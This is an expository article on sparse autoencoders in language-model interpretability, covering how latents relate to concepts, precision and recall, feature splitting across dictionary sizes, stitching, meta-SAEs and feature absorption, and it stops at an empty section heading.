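# Representing one concept as a group of sparse autoencoder features

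## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption of one latent per concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use SAEs to break vectors that are unreadable on their own into units that people can often understand. Each unit, called a latent, is active on some inputs and zero on the rest. If the texts that activate a latent are all about chemistry, a researcher will usually label it "chemistry" and then treat it as the model's chemistry detector.

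That last step goes beyond the evidence, because the texts that activate a latent show what it responds to, but not how much text about chemistry fails to activate it.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most of these numbers do not stand for just one thing. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

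According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and each direction may involve many neurons. An activation x is roughly a weighted sum, x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction of one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the current input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. The weak version has good support, since simple linear classifiers find many concepts in activations, and adding a concept's direction to an activation often changes the model's output in the expected way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as concepts that seem to lie along a curve.

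A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two properties share a single number. The first property adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value indicates the first, a negative value the second, and zero neither. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each property occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur in one input in 10,000, and a decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each property. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the properties are. Features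 that are rare can therefore share a dimension with little loss of information, but only if the decoder is nonlinear.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions each align with one neuron, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular.

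### The autoencoder and its variants

An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations alone. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Here x is the model's activation and f(x) is a list of M numbers, one for each latent. M, the dictionary size or width, is normally much larger than the number of dimensions of x. Row i of the matrix E determines how strongly latent i responds to x, and the nonlinearity σ sets most responses to zero. Column i of the matrix D, written dᵢ, is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction x̂, in proportion to its activation fᵢ(x). The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Latent i fires on an input when fᵢ(x) is above zero, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token.

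Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise a loss with two parts:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S that grows as the SAE uses more latents, and λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Dictionary sizes vary widely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of SAEs for the Qwen3 models. Its dictionaries for the smallest model are smaller,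 with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or 160.

The common variants differ in σ and in S. The older design uses a ReLU, which sets negative responses to zero, and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the activations. It trains easily but shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest responses on each token, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used this design to train 16 million latents on GPT-4. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), applies the limit to a whole batch, so one token may use a single latent and another more than 80. A JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own learned threshold, zeroes any response below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

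Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU design in *Jumping Ahead*, starting from the observation that an encoder's response to an absent feature is usually low but not always negative. A plain ReLU keeps the small positive responses, which produces false detections. JumpReLU's threshold removes them and leaves strong responses at full size, but it can also silence a latent when the feature is present but the response is weak.

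None of these losses includes a concept or a label. They train the SAE to reconstruct activations from few active latents, and those latents may not match anything a person would name. A good reconstruction also does not guarantee that the SAE has found the model's own directions. Barez and colleagues note that classical results on dictionary learning guarantee recovery of the true directions when these are close to perpendicular, a condition that activations of large language models probably do not meet. When directions overlap more, several different sparse sums can produce the same activation.

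### Latents, features and concepts

The literature uses "feature" for at least two things. Templeton and colleagues use it for the units of the SAE. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in the model's activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. To avoid confusing the two, Shi and colleagues call the SAE's units latents. Whether latents are the model's features is still in question, so finding thirty million of them is not evidence that the model has that many features.

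From here on, a latent is a unit of an SAE. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not any latent captures it. A concept is a property that a person can name and can label in inputs, such as "is about chemistry". Barez and colleagues define concepts more broadly, to include reusable pieces of information that humans have no word for. This section uses the narrower definition because the tests below require a labelled test set, which a concept without a name cannot have.

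The assumption is that one latent fires exactly when one concept is present. In *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define an interpretable unit in the same way, as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

### Precision and recall

Saying that a latent fires "exactly when" a concept is present makes two claims, and either can be true without the other. The first is that the latent fires only when the concept is present. Precision measures this as the share of inputs activating the latent that contain the concept. The second is that the latent fires every time the concept is present. Recall measures this as the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the latent. Both measures depend on the latent and the kind of cases in the test set, but precision also depends on how common the concept is there,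 since a rarer concept leaves more inputs on which the latent can fire wrongly.

The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A latent with perfect precision that catches a tenth of the cases has an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark built on artificial activations. Its 16,384 features are known in advance, unlike those of a real language model, so it can score each latent's precision, recall and F1 against the feature that the latent matches best.

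Researchers have had much better evidence on precision than on recall, because they can judge precision by reading the texts that activate a latent. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well roughly 1,000 activations of each of four latents fitted the latent's label. Strong activations almost always fitted, and weak ones fitted less well. They only spot-checked recall, which they said was hard to measure. One of their latents fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid function inputs in several programming languages, but not on typing errors in English prose. "Code error" fairly describes what activates it, but they had not shown that it covers all code errors, and they suspected that many other latents represent particular kinds.

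Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested the second claim at scale in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 snippets of text that activate a latent, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. They applied this to an SAE with a million latents, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real examples. They gave genuine examples the same rating 83% of the time, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

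Even six per cent is a generous estimate of how well latents match concepts, for two reasons. First, Tian and colleagues could test only latents that fire fairly often and still fire on shortened snippets, which probably favours simple ones. Second, and more importantly, they compared each latent with its own examples, so a latent that responds to every text on organic chemistry and to nothing else would get a perfect score but still have poor recall for "chemistry".

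### Probes and measures of overlap

Researchers usually judge how well a latent matches a named concept by comparing it with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained with labels on the model's raw activations. For example, the probe might be a logistic regression fitted to the activations of 1,000 texts, each labeled as chemistry or not. If the probe detects a case that the latent misses, the information was present in the activation. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent. In the example of two properties in one number, a linear probe does badly even though both properties can be read from the activation. A successful probe may also detect a property that the model never uses.

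In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are indisputable. They took Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and chose the latent that best matched the probe for each of the 26 letters. No SAE did as well as the probes. Sparser SAEs, those with a low L0, tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. The balance between precision and recall therefore depends partly on how the SAE was trained.

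A k-sparse probe can test whether several latents identify a concept better than one. It is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights, which Gurnee and colleagues (2023) developed in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to locate concepts in the neurons of language models. In one case, the sum of three neurons almost perfectly separated a compound word from other word combinations that shared one of its parts. Chanin and colleagues apply the same procedure to latents. They first train a probe on all latents with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those. With k = 1, the probe tests the one-latent assumption, and Gao and colleagues ran a version of this test on 61 labelled tasks to measure SAE quality. If F1 rises clearly from k = 1 to k = 2, the second latent carries information about the concept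 that the first lacks.

Two further measures compare latents with each other and need no labels. The cosine similarity of two decoder directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Templeton and colleagues found that the closest neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge latent included latents for other San Francisco sites, such as Alcatraz, while latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. Co-activation is how often two latents fire on the same input. For example, a latent for Python code and a latent for code errors would both fire on a faulty Python script.

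Cosine similarity and co-activation can disagree, because cosine similarity depends only on the directions the latents add to the reconstruction and co-activation depends only on when they fire. Redundant copies of one latent tend to score high on both. But two latents that fire on different instances of the same concept may point in nearly the same direction and never fire together.

### A chemistry latent that misses a fifth of chemistry

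Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 texts, 200 of them about chemistry, and that a latent counts as firing on a text if it fires on any token. Latent A fires on 164 texts, 160 of them about chemistry, so its precision is 0.98, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.88. Anyone who reads those 164 texts will find only four that are not about chemistry and will label the latent "chemistry".

The 40 missing texts, a fifth of the total, fall into two topics. Latent B fires on the 25 about polymers, and latent C fires on the 15 about drug synthesis. This pattern can come from feature splitting, where the dictionary divides a broad concept among narrower latents, or from feature absorption, where a narrow latent carries the general information and the general latent doesn't fire. The gaps need not be predictable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes a latent for words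 starting with S that works on 95% of them but fails on an arbitrary 5%.

The obvious fix is to treat the latents as a group and count a text as chemistry when any of them fires. Suppose B never fires outside chemistry, while C also fires on 30 texts about drug prices. Together, A and B have a recall of 0.93 with precision still at 0.98, and F1 rises to 0.95. Adding C lets the group catch all 200 chemistry texts, but precision drops to 0.85 and F1 to 0.92. Whether C belongs in the group depends on whether it is worse to miss chemistry texts or to include texts on other subjects.

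## Feature splitting and what happens as the dictionary grows

The separate latents for polymers and drug synthesis in the chemistry example may exist only because of the size of the dictionary. A smaller SAE trained on the same activations might have one latent for all of chemistry, and a much larger one might have twenty narrow latents and no general one. This is feature splitting: one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several latents in a larger one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a formal definition. If θ is the region of inputs on which the broad latent fires, and θ₁, …, θᵣ are the regions of the narrower latents, then a split means that

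θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with θⱼ ∩ θₗ ≈ ∅ for j ≠ l

In feature splitting, the narrow latents together fire on the inputs that the broad latent fired on, and they rarely fire on the same input as each other. Real dictionaries often fit this definition poorly.

### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model. In the smallest dictionary, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

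The split first looked like a bug, because one of the three latents did not fire on some base64 strings. One latent fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary ASCII text. The difference between letters and digits also mattered to the model's predictions. The tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token suggests that the next token will not be a digit, and the digit latent lowers the probability of digits.

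Latents for mathematical prose split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical text, which raised the probability of generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, one latent for "the" in machine-learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in abstract algebra and topology made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. When Bricken and colleagues linked latents that fired on similar tokens in dictionaries of different sizes, they found that latents from one level could both split and merge to form those of the next, so the links did not form a tree.

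One conjecture is that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary has no room for a whole cluster, so it returns one latent that covers roughly the whole cluster but is less specific. If that is right, the exact size of the dictionary matters less than one might think, because a small dictionary summarises a large one.

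Templeton and colleagues then saw splitting in a production model. A "San Francisco" latent in their SAE with 1 million latents became two latents at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes that splitting does not explain, because nothing near it in the smallest SAE seemed related. A concept's chance of having its own latent depended heavily on how often the concept occurred in the training data. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that still fire after training). By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

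### Three things called splitting

In the simplest case, a general concept splits into kinds, each with its own narrower latent, as mathematics splits into algebra and geometry. A person can usually name what distinguishes these latents, and any one of them firing is evidence for the general concept.

In another case, several latents are near-duplicates that share one direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests this may be why a smaller share of latents passed its tests in a 32,768-latent SAE for Llama-3.1-8B than in a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The tests examine each latent's decoder vector in isolation. If several latents carry scaled-down copies of one vector, each gets only part of the score, and all of them may fail even though their sum would pass. This is a derivation of what duplicates would do, not an observation of them. An L1 sparsity penalty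 does nothing to prevent duplicates when decoder directions have length 1, because it is the same for one latent at strength 1 as for two copies at strength 0.5. A penalty on the number of active latents is twice as large for the two copies.

The last case is composition, in which a latent in the larger dictionary combines several simpler features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can give every combination its own, so only one fires on each input. This also lowers the L1 penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, the penalty is 2 with two separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, with a single latent pointing along their sum. The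 larger dictionary gives sparser activations but no new information about colours or shapes.

These cases call for different groups. Duplicates that fire together belong in one group, and their activations should be added. Latents for kinds of mathematics belong in one group that counts as active when any member fires. A "blue square" latent belongs to both the group for blue and the group for square, so composition makes the groups overlap.

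### Detecting a split inside one dictionary

Chanin and colleagues look for splits within a single SAE instead of comparing dictionaries. They raise k by one in a k-sparse probe and check whether F1 increases by more than a threshold of τ = 0.03. If it does, they count the k + 1 latents as a probable split.

Their example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, trained on the earliest layer they examined. For words that start with L, F1 jumps when k increases from 1 to 2. One of the two latents fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital "L", so each alone misses many cases. For the letter N, F1 stays about level as k grows, which suggests that one latent already does about as well as a group would. Chanin and colleagues chose τ after looking at cases like L, where a split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Across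 the Gemma Scope SAEs, splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

The test can show that a concept is spread over several latents, but not that those latents split from a single latent in a smaller dictionary. It also misses duplicates that always fire together, because the second copy adds no information for the probe and so produces no jump. A concept spread evenly over very many latents produces no jump either. Suppose 100 latents with perfect precision each catch 1% of the cases. One latent gives an F1 of about 0.02 and two give about 0.04, so the first increase is below 0.03 and the test detects no split. Interpreting the test therefore requires the final F1 at large k as well as the size of each jump.

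### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries directly with a method they call SAE stitching. Each latent adds its own contribution to the reconstruction, so they can move a latent, with its encoder and decoder weights, from one SAE to another trained on the same activations. The change in reconstruction error shows whether the receiving SAE already had the latent's information.

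They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. For each latent in the larger of two dictionaries, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any direction in the smaller one. They called the latent novel if this similarity was below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent if it was above. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on where adding a latent stops helping and starts to hurt.

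An earlier post by the same two lead authors, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the smallest pair. They added each of the 1,536 latents of the larger SAE, one at a time, to the SAE with 768:

| Type of latent | Number that lowered the error | Number that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

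Nearly all novel latents lowered the error when added to the small SAE, and adding all 657 cut it by almost 10%. One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", while its closest match in the small SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "report". Most reconstruction latents raised the error because the small SAE already represented their information, so the stitched SAE included it twice. The similarity threshold separates the two groups only roughly, since almost a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error.

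To avoid double counting, Leask and colleagues swap reconstruction latents in instead of adding them. They link every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents connected by a chain of links form a group, and the researchers replace the group's latents from the small SAE with those from the large one. Adding novel latents raises L0, while swapping usually lowers it because the large SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. Most single swaps also raise the error, however. By alternating the two steps, they moved from 768 latents to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step.

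Large dictionaries therefore split up information that small ones captured and also add information that small ones missed. Chance differences between training runs explain little of the added information, because 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold when the two dictionaries were the same size.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on decoder directions. In the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, cosine similarity between directions closely tracked similarity between activations when the cosine similarity was above 0.5 (R² = 0.87). But *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither measure constrains the other in general, even among SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. A high cosine similarity between a broad latent and a narrow one is therefore a reason to test whether they belong together, but it doesn't establish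 that they do.

### Taking latents apart with meta-SAEs

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which is what composition would produce. To examine this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first one's decoder directions dᵢ rather than on text or model activations. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction as a sparse sum of "meta-latents". For the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction.

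A latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German names and words, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To check such decompositions at scale, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from a small SAE and retraining the encoder reduced accuracy only slightly.

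Meta-SAEs can also show what changes when a latent splits. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier account of the work, Bussmann, Pearce and Leask trained one meta-SAE on the latent directions from all eight GPT-2 dictionaries. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, one latent fired on the word "talk" and used one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary with 49,152, it had split into seven latents. One was a near-copy that used only the same meta-latent, while others combined it with a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, for the start of a sentence, or for phrases such as "let's". The researchers warned that the pattern may be partly an artefact, since latents that recur at several dictionary sizes carry extra weight in the meta-SAE's training.

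The researchers also caution that the decomposition loses information. In the main experiment it explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so whatever is specific to Einstein may lie in the remainder. The results come from a small model, and the researchers do not claim that meta-latents are the true atoms of its computation. A meta-SAE may just learn common combinations of combinations. One reader of the post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE might find structure even in an ideal dictionary, as long as dropping rare properties added little to its error.

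An experiment on city names gave mixed support. The researchers removed some of the Tokyo latent's meta-latents and added one from Paris. GPT-2 then favoured French as the language of Tokyo and the euro as its currency, while still placing the city in Japan. This gave finer control than replacing the whole latent. But they could also make the model place Tokyo in France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us", and they found their own explanation of this unsatisfactory. Meta-SAEs give good evidence that a latent's direction shares components with other latents, but weaker evidence that the labels on those components describe what the model uses.

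### Whether a latent maps to a fixed set

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. The novel latents show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE results suggest that the latents of larger ones are not atomic. They conclude that no single size gives canonical units, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

A latent in a small dictionary does not necessarily map to a well-defined set in a larger one. Some sets overlap, because a latent in the larger dictionary can have several parents. The sets also depend on the threshold, because one extra link can merge two groups. And a concept can gain latents that have no parent in the smaller dictionary. For example, if a small dictionary has a chemistry latent and a larger one adds a latent for a rare element, the new latent may have a low cosine similarity to the old one and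 count as novel, although it belongs in a chemistry group. A researcher who builds the group from the old latent's nearest neighbours would miss it.

Many latents persist as the dictionary grows. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents found by SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. The researchers also followed three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), and recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some parent concepts became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then came back at larger sizes.

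They explain this with a theory in which representations are sums of "atomic" features. If the number of active latents per input is set correctly, larger dictionaries should recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. A latent for a tree beside a sidewalk might be useful in a tiny dictionary, but describing a tree alone would require another latent to cancel the sidewalk. Separate latents for "tree" and "sidewalk" avoid the need for this correction. Under this theory, splitting is a problem at intermediate dictionary sizes that further growth can fix. This work is the best current evidence that many latents are stable across sizes, but it comes from embedding models and concerns single latents. A parent latent that returns in a larger dictionary is also little help to someone who must use the size at which it is missing.

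A larger dictionary is not reliably better for a given concept. When Leask and colleagues predicted labels from the single best GPT-2 latent on eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model that represents images and text. Larger dictionaries match more labels by chance, as seen in untrained SAEs, so the study subtracts that effect. On a dataset of annotated images, the corrected score peaked at 512 latents for one type of SAE and at 256 for another. Matching each concept to several latents consistently beat matching it to one.

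The natural next step would be to match groups of latents across dictionary sizes, by taking the set that represents a labelled concept in one dictionary and measuring how much of it a set in another dictionary recovers. No published study appears to do this. Stitching comes close because it swaps connected groups of latents, but it defines those groups by the similarity of their directions, and nobody has tested them as detectors of a concept.

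Suvorikova and colleagues supply a suitable measure. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, as a share of the total for its dictionary. They then compute a transport plan, which assigns the weight of one dictionary to the latents of another so that similar latents are paired as far as possible and every latent's weight is used exactly once. A smoothing term spreads the assignments slightly. If P(I, J) is the weight that the plan sends from group I to group J, and a(I) is the total weight of group I, then

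θ(I, J) = P(I, J) / a(I)

is the fraction of the first group that the second one carries.

In an ideal split, narrow latents share the parent's direction and divide its inputs among themselves, and this fraction equals the share of the parent's squared activation that they carry. If three narrow latents carry 60%, 30% and 10%, the plan assigns them exactly those shares, and the group receives 100%. The parent's activation similarity to each latent is the square root of its share, or about 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. Matching single latents at a threshold of 0.7 would find only the largest and miss 40% of the parent. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so the assigned shares may not match this exactly. The paper's experiments cover four language models, but they compare SAEs trained from different seeds, not SAEs of different sizes.

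### A real taxonomy or a product of the objective

If splitting follows distinctions that the model makes, the latents of a large dictionary correspond to the model's concepts, and a group of them is a real category with its members. But the latents may be arbitrary pieces of something the model represents as a whole if the sparsity objective produces the splits.

The best argument that split latents reflect real distinctions in the model is that they affect its predictions differently. The latents for "the" in machine-learning text and "the" in algebra text make different nouns more likely, so the model must distinguish these contexts somehow. But it could produce the same predictions by combining a feature for "mathematical text" with one for "machine learning", so the different predictions don't show that each context is a basic unit.

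Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that splitting comes from the objective. He studies dictionaries that minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, without the limits that a real encoder imposes, and derives a condition that every optimum must satisfy. For any latent, the condition restricts the angles between its direction and the others, according to the range of values that the other latents take while it is off. For example, whenever a "dog" latent is off, a "labrador" latent is off too, so the range of "labrador" shrinks to a single point. The condition can then hold only if the two directions coincide. A parent and its child therefore cannot coexist in an optimal dictionary, even if the model represents both. The conflict disappears if separate latents for each breed replace the parent, or if the parent is silent wherever the child is active,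 which is feature absorption.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations in about 14 million pairs of latents on text resembling the SAE's training data. Violations did appear on code and on French and German Wikipedia, and they tended to involve one latent that fired only when another did. If a dictionary has no parent latent, that is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

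Under the same theory, the optimum with unlimited latents can give every data point its own latent, because one latent that points straight at an input gives a lower loss than two that combine to reconstruct it. Splitting stops earlier if many inputs lie along the same ray or if the sparsity penalty is strong, since a new latent helps only while some input's reconstruction error exceeds a limit set by the penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports results that fit this. In toy networks with 64 hidden neurons, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but kept rising at every size tested if it was weak. This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs split more, but they measured how many latents shared a letter at given dictionary sizes, not whether the total keeps growing.

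Shi and colleagues describe an artificial distribution on which a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieves a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. Random latents cannot reflect a taxonomy, so a lower loss is not evidence that a finer division is real.

Dorrell's result rules out parents and children in the same dictionary, while the theory of Peng and colleagues predicts them, because the two constrain sparsity differently. Dorrell's objective penalizes every unit of activation. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents per input, so a parent can fire alongside its child without penalty if both fit within the limit. Their uniqueness theorem also requires the features in each combination to vary in strength independently. A single "blue square" latent can replace separate "blue" and "square" latents only if the two features always appear in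 the same proportion. Which theory better describes a real SAE depends on the SAE's penalty, whether its limit on active latents suits the data, and how much the feature strengths vary.

A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post proposed telling the possibilities apart by measuring how often the split latents fire together. If latent X splits into X₁, X₂ and X₃, and these often fire together in varying mixtures, they probably span a shared subspace, as red, green and blue span the space of colours. If they fire together as rarely as unrelated latents do, they are separate variations on a concept, and X is the broader category. The reader suggested testing this on the days of the week. Bussmann and Leask replied that a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary splits into individual days in the 49,152-latent dictionary, and that its direction is close to the average of theirs. The larger dictionary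 also has latents that fire on several days.

The experiment is easy to run and worth running, but finding that latents fire together would be more informative than finding that they exclude one another. Splitting under a sparsity penalty produces mutually exclusive latents whether or not the model has such categories, so exclusion is very weak evidence for a taxonomy. The nine latents for coloured shapes would exclude one another, although the structure underneath is two independent properties. Even the weekdays are ambiguous. The reader expected seven mutually exclusive latents arranged around a heptagon in a plane, which would make them both separate alternatives and points in a shared subspace. Because the penalty discourages latents from firing together, those that regularly do so are probably duplicates or components of something larger, and it would be a mistake to treat them as rival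 categories.

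## Feature absorption and why a general latent falls silent

The pressure against latents firing together also affects a parent concept and a child concept that each have their own latent. Every input that contains the child also contains the parent, so both latents should fire on it. In feature absorption, only the child's latent fires. Its decoder direction includes the parent's direction, so the parent's latent isn't needed for that input. The parent's latent still fires on the parent's other cases. Chanin and colleagues named the effect in 2024 and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

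### A worked example

Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors that represent a parent concept and a child concept. The parent is present in 10% of inputs and the child in 2%, always together with the parent. The activation is then p on 8% of inputs, p + c on 2%, and zero on the rest.

A faithful code has one latent with direction p and one with direction c, each firing at strength 1. In the absorbing code, the child's latent points along p + c and reconstructs that sum by itself, so the parent's latent fires only on the 8% of inputs without the child. Decoder directions normally have length 1 and p + c has length √2, so the child's latent must fire at strength √2 to reconstruct it.

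| | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent fires on | 10% of inputs | 8% of inputs |
| Child latent fires on | 2% of inputs | 2% of inputs |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per input (L0) | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| L1 cost per input | 0.12 | 0.08 + 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.108 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

The absorbing code is sparser by both measures and reconstructs equally well. The parent latent's precision is still 100%, so the texts that activate it don't reveal the cases it misses.

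Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty favours absorption at every intermediate stage. They let a number δ run from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbing). The parent's encoder becomes p − δc and the child's decoder direction becomes c + δp. On an input with the child, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ, and the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. Their proof leaves the length of decoder directions free, so the L1 cost falls in a straight line from 0.12 to 0.10. With directions of length 1 it is

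0.08 + 0.02 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which also falls all the way, to 0.108. Some SAEs leave the lengths free but multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction in the penalty. Dorrell shows that this loss has the same optima up to scaling, so it favours absorption too. L0, by contrast, stays at 0.12 until δ reaches 1, because both latents keep firing until then.

Using one latent instead of two reduces the sparsity penalty more when the child's own component is longer. If the activation is p + 5c, the penalty is 6 with two separate latents and √26, or about 5.10, with one. Adding the parent's direction to the child's latent therefore raises the penalty by about 0.10, while a separate latent for the parent would raise it by 1.

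Small SAEs learn this code. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each latent recovered one of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

When feature strengths vary, the parent's latent can still fire weakly alongside the child. An absorbing latent represents parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent has to correct for changes in that ratio. In a variant of the experiment, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when parent and child both had strength 1, at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and not at all when it was 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. They also saw it when 5% of the child's occurrences lacked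 the parent, so it can happen even if the child doesn't always occur with the parent.

A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it also showed absorption. In that experiment the SAE could use an average of two latents per input, while the average input contained 2.14 features, based on the stated probabilities. Absorbing the child lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit.

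### The first-letter study

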